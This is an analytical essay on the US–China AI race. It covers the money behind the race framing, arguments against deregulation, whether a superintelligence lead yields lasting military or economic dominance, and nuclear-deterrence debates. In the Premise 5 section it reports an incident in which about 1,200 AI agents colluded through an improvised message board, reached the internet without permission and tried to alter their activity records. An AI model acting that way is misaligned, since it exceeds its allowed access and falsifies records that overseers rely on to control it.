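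McInerney's main finding is that American coverage often presents the competition as a clash between civilisations and portrays the Chinese as devious and untrustworthy. The study compares this with American fears of Japan in the 1980s and connects such fears with suspicion of Asian Americans. Cooperation looks naive if the two civilisations are opposed by nature. The study shows what this language implies better than it shows how common the language is, because a search for "AI arms race" will mostly find articles that use the phrase.

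*Mainframes*, an analysis of news coverage by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that most of the Americans who used the competition to urge action came from the technology industry, the Senate or the Defense Department. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the industry, and Leach found that participants dismissed some alternatives to the industry's preferred rules as "anti-American".

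These studies support the claim that industry helped spread the race framing, but officials also spread it for their own reasons. Schmidt moved between industry and government, so it is not always possible to tell which of them an argument came from.

### Money on several sides

The campaign to deny China chips had wealthy backers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave money to CSET and RAND, both of which shaped thinking about the controls. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay called for a vast expansion of computing power to beat China, then started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, much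 of it in chips, energy and data centers.

The case for selling chips abroad and cutting rules at home had wealthy backers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman personally. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

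Military suppliers can profit under either policy. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the industry is divided over export controls on chips. The AI Now Institute points out that talk of an arms race once helped technology companies in general, but the controls have closed a huge market to Nvidia and upset Oracle.

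Critics of the framing also have backers. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The article on the race was written by a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center, which the foundation also funds. To its credit, the article discloses both connections and criticises the foundation's part in the chip controls. McInerney was a fellow of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

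All this money helps to explain why Washington heard these arguments so often, but it does not show whether they are right. China competes with America in AI whether or not Palantir profits from saying so. Even Graylin, who doubts the story of a race to AGI, says the competition and its risks are real.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has made the most systematic case against using the race to oppose regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and write the rules later. He argues that even if the race is real, this approach makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first without safeguards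 leaves the country safer overall.

Abiri argues that leads do not last. He cites a popular ranking in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a well-known mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, which is a better guide than scores on tests that have become too easy. But seven months is still a short lead to give up safety rules for. Abiri's argument is weaker when applied to chips, as is a similar one by Arbel and Tokson.

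Most of Abiri's evidence on the burden of rules comes from other industries. After a 1992 law introduced fees to pay for drug reviews, the American regulator's median review time eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40%. These cases show that regulators can be made faster, but they don't compare regulation with having no regulation, which is the alternative that many AI companies want. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's banking reform after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

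His most relevant example is China, which has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023 and whose regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the technology company Baidu, for about six months while they assessed its security. This refutes the claim that Chinese companies race ahead without restraint, but it also shows how long a slow procedure can delay a release. Six months is most of a seven-month lead, whereas two weeks of compulsory testing would use up about 7% of it. While regulators examine a model, its developer loses sales and user feedback but can keep training the next one.

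Supporters of the race framing also argue that rules would bind only one side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects that America would obey any agreement on AI and that China's Communist Party would ensure China did not. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. The objection is serious for a treaty that nobody can verify, but weaker for domestic law, because China also regulates its own companies and Baidu had to wait for its regulators. Still, Beijing dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and most leading Chinese models later cleared the regulatory process within weeks. Strict American safety tests could therefore be a heavier burden than the current Chinese rules.

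Abiri finally argues that racing without safeguards makes a country less safe. He expects it to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody controls. American law cannot stop a Chinese lab from releasing a dangerous model, but the most capable models are usually American, so for some months American rules may be the only ones that apply to a new danger. Rules that required American labs to guard their models against theft, or to detect fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic says Chinese labs used to copy its models, would raise the labs' costs but also make it harder for rivals to catch up.

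The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* refers to a cycle in which each country loosens its rules for fear of the other. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described to Transformer how this can happen. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

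## The argument that the first country to superintelligence gains lasting dominance

Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a more exact version of the "global dominance" in the White House's Action Plan. It means a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Bostrom calls the lasting result a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Better fighter jets make a country more likely to win a war, but a decisive strategic advantage could let it stop every other country from ever challenging it. Mateusz examines the idea in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis.

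### The argument in full

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most detailed case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the best human scientists, inventing weapons day and night. They might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

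He proposes that America offer China a deal, rather than try to conquer it, once it is clear that America will win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He fears that a dictator might reach superintelligence first and make his rule permanent with robot soldiers and police that never rebel.

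In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that an "entente" of democracies, rather than a single country, use powerful AI to gain "robust military superiority" (quoted in Mateusz). The alliance would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asked whether a dictator or a rogue company could use such AI to gain "decisive or dominant power over the world as a whole".

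The argument needs five premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. AI systems that do AI research turn a small lead into a large one.
3. The lead lasts long enough to be useful.
4. The leader can convert it into military power before rivals respond.
5. The leading state controls both the AI system and the company that built it.

Even if all five are true, that does not mean a country should race. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could give America such an advantage from the claims that American dominance would be good and that racing is still the best policy once rivals react.

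### Premise 1: superintelligence soon

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence soon afterwards. Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. As of December 2026, no released system is a superintelligence, but the early dates look less far-fetched than they once did. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have been more convincing than his forecasts about politics.

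AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, a trend that supports a short timeline. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if this continues, AI systems will complete projects worth several months of human work by mid-2028.

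However, a system could complete long projects without outperforming everyone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that METR's benchmark covers routine professional computer work, with tasks of up to 16 hours. Even an infinite score would show only that a system never fails at that kind of work. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, as many leaders of frontier labs expect. AI researchers in the large 2023 survey were more sceptical. Their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that estimates have fallen quickly since.

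When superintelligence arrives matters because the argument is about a lead that exists now. A seven-month American lead could be very important if superintelligence arrives in 2028, but it is poor evidence of who will be ahead in 2047.

### Premise 2: a small lead grows

I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Two opposing effects determine whether it would. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, which speeds up progress, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. If the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, progress accelerates. Otherwise it slows down, even if machines do all the research.

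Chan and colleagues put this into an equation for a time when AI does all AI research:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research labour speeds up discovery, β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. Researchers often compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β. If r equals 1, software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r exceeds 1, progress accelerates, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

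Chan and colleagues take average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from earlier research, a difference of 0.39. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for improvements in software alone. The table compares their case with one in which β exceeds λ by the same amount.

| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if λ − β = 0.39 | Months needed if λ − β = −0.39 |
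|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Third | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 13.3 |

In the accelerating case, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The data cannot yet show which column is closer to the truth. The earlier research covered three areas of AI and produced central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of them the 90% range of uncertainty extends well below 1. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

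The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical pieces. He argues that the idea depends on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find, slow steps hold up fast ones and hardware has physical limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent an intelligence explosion.

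Computing power is one possible bottleneck. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens of text a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could in principle run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But these AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, though it might if small experiments can predict what will work in large models.

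Time is another bottleneck. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. In a simple model from 1985, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the machine researchers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. After four years, the speed is infinite. Ord shows that such a result requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which he considers very unlikely. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and making a new kind of chip can take years.

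Ord finds a less extreme course more plausible. Growth would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, continue for a while at a faster but steady rate, and level off as the systems approached some limit. The faster period could still widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, so dominance does not require infinite growth. But if both countries face the same limit, the rival would reach it a few months after the leader, and the leader would lose its advantage unless it had already used it. Ord also considers it possible that different intelligence explosions would end at different levels, in which case the gap could remain.

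Evidence that AI is helping to build AI has grown quickly. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued in December 2025 that no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement and that models' loss, their error in predicting text, showed no sign of acceleration. The point about loss is now out of date, at least for OpenAI, whose published figures have improved much faster since early 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that AI handled 26% of the company's research and development by itself in August 2026, with people giving only broad direction, up from 1% in March. Amodei, quoted by Lockwood, wrote in January that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor on its own.

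These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research, which is still limited by waiting for experiments. The feedback loop exists, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, judge that productivity gains are still below the level needed for one, though probably approaching it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that gains over a few generations of AI systems would not prove that the acceleration will continue.

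### Premise 3: the lead lasts

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. A rival can shorten that gap in several ways:

- **Distillation**, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, requires access to the stronger model.
- **Open-weight release** gives everyone a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones.
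- **Espionage** could give a rival the methods behind a model or the weights themselves.

Aschenbrenner himself doubts that the lead would last without much better security. He wrote in 2024 that China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He argued that someone could explain the essential recipe for a leading model in an hour-long call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use it. Stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher would help China even more, because it could then start its own intelligence explosion without training a model.

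Secrecy would close some of these routes. During an intelligence explosion, a lab might keep its best systems for its own research, as OpenAI did with the internal model that solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, so they would have to rely on spying or their own discoveries.

A thief would also need computing power to run the stolen model. The United States has about seven times China's share of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, so it could run about seven times as many copies of the same system. Aschenbrenner expected China to close much of this gap within a few years by mass-producing older-generation chips and building power stations faster than the United States. China has the electricity, but Huawei's chip output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. The American lead in chips therefore looks much more durable than the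 lead in ideas, although the next trade deal could change the export controls that protect it.

### A six-month lead at two speeds

Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems become able to do all AI research. The value of its lead depends on the pace of progress after that. The table compares today's pace, at which Chan and colleagues assume software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, with a pace ten times as fast.

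| What a six-month lead means | Progress at today's pace | Progress ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Progress the leader makes in six months | half a year's worth | five years' worth |
| Leader's advantage in software efficiency | about 2.5 times | about 10,000 times |
| Time a rival needs to reach the same level at today's pace | six months | five years |
| Lead that remains if the rival copies every advance a month later | one month's worth | ten months' worth |
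| Extra time to build factories and weapons | six months | six months |

At today's pace, a country with a six-month lead has a somewhat better product. At ten times that pace, the two countries' systems would differ by more than today's models differ from the first version of ChatGPT, unless software hits a limit before it becomes 10,000 times more efficient. If the rival then speeds up as well, it stays six months behind, which is equivalent to five years of progress at today's pace. Good spying greatly reduces the gap at either pace.

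The same arithmetic applies to Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. If weapons research also went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress in military technology, well short of the coalition's 20 to 30. Matching the coalition's advantage would take a lead of two to three years, which roughly fits his claim about a lead of one to three years. For a six-month lead to be enough, weapons research would have to go 40 to 60 times as fast, or the leader would need a shortcut such as a crippling cyberattack.

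*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also uses the example of a tenfold speed-up and describes the feedback loop as a path to "strategic monopoly". But the table's last row is the same at both speeds, because even if a faster researcher can design a submarine detector in a week, somebody still has to build it and put it in the sea.

### Premise 4: the lead becomes military power

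Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and a country that can destroy its attacker's cities is dangerous to attack however outdated its tanks are. Nikita Lalwani told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence rests on "second-strike capability", the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of the United States, which cannot simply impose its will on Russia despite being 15 times richer.

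Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove this protection. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across borders and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He also expects hacking that could shut down a military with older technology. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale agrees that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical.

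James Fearon, a political scientist, replies in the 2025 RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues that rivals would have many countermeasures, even without AGI of their own:

| Threat to nuclear forces | Fearon's countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Sensors that find submarines and mobile missiles | decoys, hidden stores of weapons, aircraft kept in the air, submarines in large lakes such as Baikal |
| Near-perfect missile defence | hypersonic missiles that change course at random, weapons sent into orbit, undersea drones, bombs smuggled in ahead of time |
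| Cyberattack on command systems | stricter separation from outside networks, stronger encryption, printed code tables |

Fearon's main point is that a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time, and that nobody can rehearse it. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 90% chance of destroying all ten, and about a 10% chance that at least one survives to fire on its cities. If the chance for each submarine is 95%, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. A single breakthrough that let the attacker find submarines anywhere in the ocean would improve these odds, because the attempts would no longer be independent, but the attacker would still have to deal with missile trucks, bombers and hidden weapons stores at the same time.

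Fearon uses North Korea to show what a small nuclear force can do. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, and before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. Fearon compares war between great powers in that era to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A regime fighting to survive may accept more risk than a richer country that only wants to change the regime's behaviour.

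The best reply to Fearon is that the countermeasures he describes would take years to build, and a leading country whose technology advanced ten times as fast might strike before they were ready. But the leading country would also need years to build enough sensors, drones and interceptors, while its rival's missiles already exist. Fearon notes that turning even a brilliant idea into a weapon requires factories, production methods and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Robots might shorten that work, but building them would also take time.

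Cyberattack is the most plausible way around this problem, because software doesn't have to be made in a factory. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a modest lead could become decisive. Fearon thinks countries can protect their nuclear command systems. Even if an attack disabled them, he thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. He is less confident about conventional forces. He accepts that a country could gain a great deal in the short run if it could shut down an enemy's communications and sensors while protecting its own, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

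The disagreement is partly about how much retaliation a leader would accept. By pimpale's definition, success requires destroying almost all of the enemy's weapons, so that the remaining damage is bearable. Fearon doubts that many leaders would risk their cities on an untested forecast. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals and presidents, but argues that such an AI would create worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

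Fearon has the stronger case for the near future. Aschenbrenner shows that superintelligence might produce new weapons, but he does not show that it would get all of them working, in secret, before nuclear-armed rivals changed their forces or attacked first.

Military superiority would also fall short of domination because it would not guarantee political control. Mateusz points out that America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. However, those opponents did not face superintelligence, and America limited the force it used. A leading country that wanted its values to prevail would also have to limit its force, since it could not convert a population to democracy by killing it.

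### Premise 5: the state controls the system and the company

In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would build superintelligence with their own money and staff, rather than the government. According to Segal, the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He warns that labs with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or make new weapons to seize power for themselves.

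The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows how unsettled its relationship with AI companies is. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished the company by declaring it a supply chain risk, while the American military was depending on its model, Claude, in operations in Iran.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the government take over the leading AI labs. That would give officials more control but also concentrate it in fewer hands. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. Whoever commanded the machines could therefore dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, and neither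 America nor democracy would then have won.

Amodei's alliance faces a similar difficulty. If only one member holds the superintelligence, its allies are as defenceless against that member as its enemies are. Sharing the superintelligence among all the members is fairer but weakens the alliance's advantage, because spies have more places to steal it from and no single government can decide how to use it.

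Lasting dominance also requires the system to obey the country that controls it. Chan and colleagues give new details of the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to alter the records of what they had done. These systems were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI eventually stopped them, but the incident casts doubt on a plan that depends on perfect control.

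### How much each premise supports

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups, which differ mainly on how fast AI will advance and whether people can control it:

| Doctrine | Pace of progress | Control over superintelligence | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | very fast | its makers keep control | the first to build it overpowers everyone else |
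| Extinction | very fast | its makers lose control | humanity dies out or permanently loses power |
| Replacement | slower or less transformative | not the central question | machines take over much human work, but the world order survives |

Aschenbrenner's views and Amodei's alliance plan belong to the dominance doctrine. Max Tegmark also expects very powerful AI, but in *The AGI Entente Delusion* he calls the alliance strategy "fundamentally flawed". Fearon fits none of the doctrines well, because he thinks machines could far exceed human ability but still expects nuclear deterrence to survive. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are not strict and that many experts hedge between them.

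The dominance argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. These figures are illustrative, and a very strong feedback loop would make several of the premises more likely. Even a 17% chance of lasting dominance would deserve a government's attention, but it would not justify treating the outcome as certain.

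The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that AI can recursively improve itself and that the leading country can use it to defeat nuclear deterrence. Without a strong feedback loop, a six-month lead does not grow. If nuclear deterrence holds, even an enormous lead does not let a country dictate to China or Russia. Lasting dominance also depends on military power, because AI progress may level off and let rivals catch up unless the leader has used its advantage to stop their programmes by force or threat.

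The weaker conclusion that better AI would give a country a limited advantage requires far fewer assumptions. Such a country might bargain from a stronger position, defend its networks better, or win a limited war over territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. Fearon's precedents are Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine, whose drones helped stall the Russian advance. These gains require neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion, but the country's military must put new AI into service before its rival does. A seven-month lead would help little if the military takes five years to buy a new system.

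## The argument that AI decides which economies dominate

A country with better AI could outgrow its rivals economically, even though nuclear weapons may stop it from conquering them. The economic argument for AI supremacy has two versions. One is that AI will replace most human labour and make the leading economy grow so fast that it becomes far larger than the rest. The other, closer to David Sacks's target of 80% of the world market, is that the leader will sell chips, models and technical standards that other countries cannot do without.

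### Labour that money can build

An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, but it cannot turn it into more workers. Adding machines alone brings smaller and smaller gains because somebody has to run them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider what would happen if AI removed this limit. One of their models is a standard formula for output:

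Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

In a simple model of economic growth, output depends on labour, capital such as machines and buildings, and the level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by about 23%, whereas doubling both capital and labour doubles it. If AI systems can do people's jobs, a country can double its labour by buying chips and electricity. The extra output pays for more AI workers and machines, which produce still more output.

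The speed of this cycle depends on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about $15,000 for hardware that computes as fast as a human brain. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by about 30% a year, even if technology did not improve. At twice the price, it would have to invest about 32% to grow as fast. The estimate assumes that software can use computing power as efficiently as the brain does, but nobody has shown that it can.

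If AI workers also invent things, growth could keep accelerating, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate, even as new ideas become harder to find, if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by at least 60% without any new inventions. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year, and in 2023 they estimated about a 50% chance of it this century.

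### How much a growth gap matters

If one economy grows by 10% a year and another by 3%, the first economy's size relative to the second is multiplied by 1.10/1.03, or about 1.068, each year, and doubles in about ten and a half years. If the first grows by 30% instead, the ratio doubles in about three years. The ratio stops rising if the slower economy later matches the leader's growth rate, so the table also shows how far ahead the leader would be in that case.

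| Leader's growth, against 3% elsewhere | Time for its relative size to double | Gain in relative size if rivals match its growth after seven months | Gain if they match it after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 years | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 10.5 years | 4% | 39% |
| 30% | 3 years | 15% | 220% |

American models lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months, which would not be enough to make one economy dominant even with explosive growth. But the American lead in computing power is much larger. If China could not make or buy enough chips, its delay might be closer to five years. This version of the argument therefore depends more on the lead in hardware than on the lead in models.

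### Weak links

The main objection to explosive growth is that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back everything else. Economists call these tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a computer can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much these tasks matter. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and everything else stayed the same. Output would then rise by this factor:

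(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. They count all the work a person could do remotely at a computer as a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise total output by less than a fifth, but the result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

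Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in income per person rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. They mark their numbers as preliminary and call one step "heroic" because it relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each period.

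The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes once machines can do every task, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that land, energy or regulation could hold it back. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between forecasts to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The expected timing of automation also matters. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites 13% growth in 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest case but forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner.

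### What economists expect

Most economists forecast annual growth far below 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American growth of 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with a range of 1% to 7%. For the same scenario and year, the AI experts forecast 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

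The institute calculates that growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. A rival that started at the same size but missed out on rapid AI progress would therefore be a fifth smaller than America by then. That would be a serious disadvantage, but far from domination by America.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think AI's abilities are already exploding, but call economic growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% more reasonable. Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

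Economists have never observed an economy with machines that can do almost any job, so their caution may partly reflect past experience. The survey also ended before most of the advances of 2026. However, its respondents disagreed mainly about how much highly capable AI would change the economy, and a new proof or a better coding model does little to settle that disagreement.

### Dependence as leverage

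A growth gap takes years to build up, but a supplier of something hard to replace can apply pressure at once. The cost of switching suppliers limits that pressure, however valuable AI is. If a country would need to spend $6 billion on new chips and rewritten software to replace its American AI supplier, it should accept demands that cost it less than that, such as higher prices or a ban on Chinese equipment, and refuse any that cost more.

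A company can cut off access to a model or a rented data center within minutes, but a ban on new chip sales hurts gradually, because the chips a country already owns keep working as they fall behind newer ones. Technical standards give weaker leverage, because engineers who have written software for one company's chips can still switch to another's if they adapt it.

AI Frontiers describes how a government could use this leverage without stopping sales. The government could attach conditions to export approvals and offer access to AI in exchange for natural resources, factory capacity or a promise to keep the rival's products out. The Biden administration tried something similar with its "diffusion framework", since rescinded, which let only a favoured group of countries import large numbers of advanced chips. According to AI Frontiers, pressure in a commercial contest is likely to be subtle,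 much as big oil producers adjust the flow of oil but rarely shut it off.

Open-weight models weaken this leverage because customers can easily switch to them, but they still need chips to run. Free Chinese models could even increase demand for Nvidia's hardware. Moonshot's reliance on overseas computing power suggests that control over chips still matters a great deal.

Production of substitutes for those chips is growing but still small. In July 2025 AI Frontiers estimated that new chips from Huawei and Amazon that year amounted to nearly a tenth of all the AI chips added in 2024. But Amazon is an American company, so its chips reduce Nvidia's power more than the US government's. Huawei is the real alternative for a country that fears American pressure, though it still makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. Each threat to cut off supply gives customers another reason to pay for alternatives,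 so a government that uses its leverage often will probably have less of it later.

### Ding's historical argument

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the advantage, even if others invented it or lead the industry that makes it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, improve work in many industries but take decades to do so. The usual theory is that a country becomes dominant by leading the most exciting new industries, and Ding thinks leaders are mistaken to focus on that kind of lead. He tests the two theories on three periods.

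| Period | Celebrated new industry and its leader | Technology that Ding considers decisive | Country that spread it most widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | cotton textiles, Britain | iron machinery | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | chemicals, Germany | machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
| 1960–2000 | consumer electronics and memory chips, Japan | computers | United States |

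Ding attributes these differences to education and training. Spreading a technology takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a brewery or a railway, work that a few brilliant inventors cannot do. Britain had many skilled mechanics. The United States later trained more mechanical engineers, and then more programmers, than its rivals.

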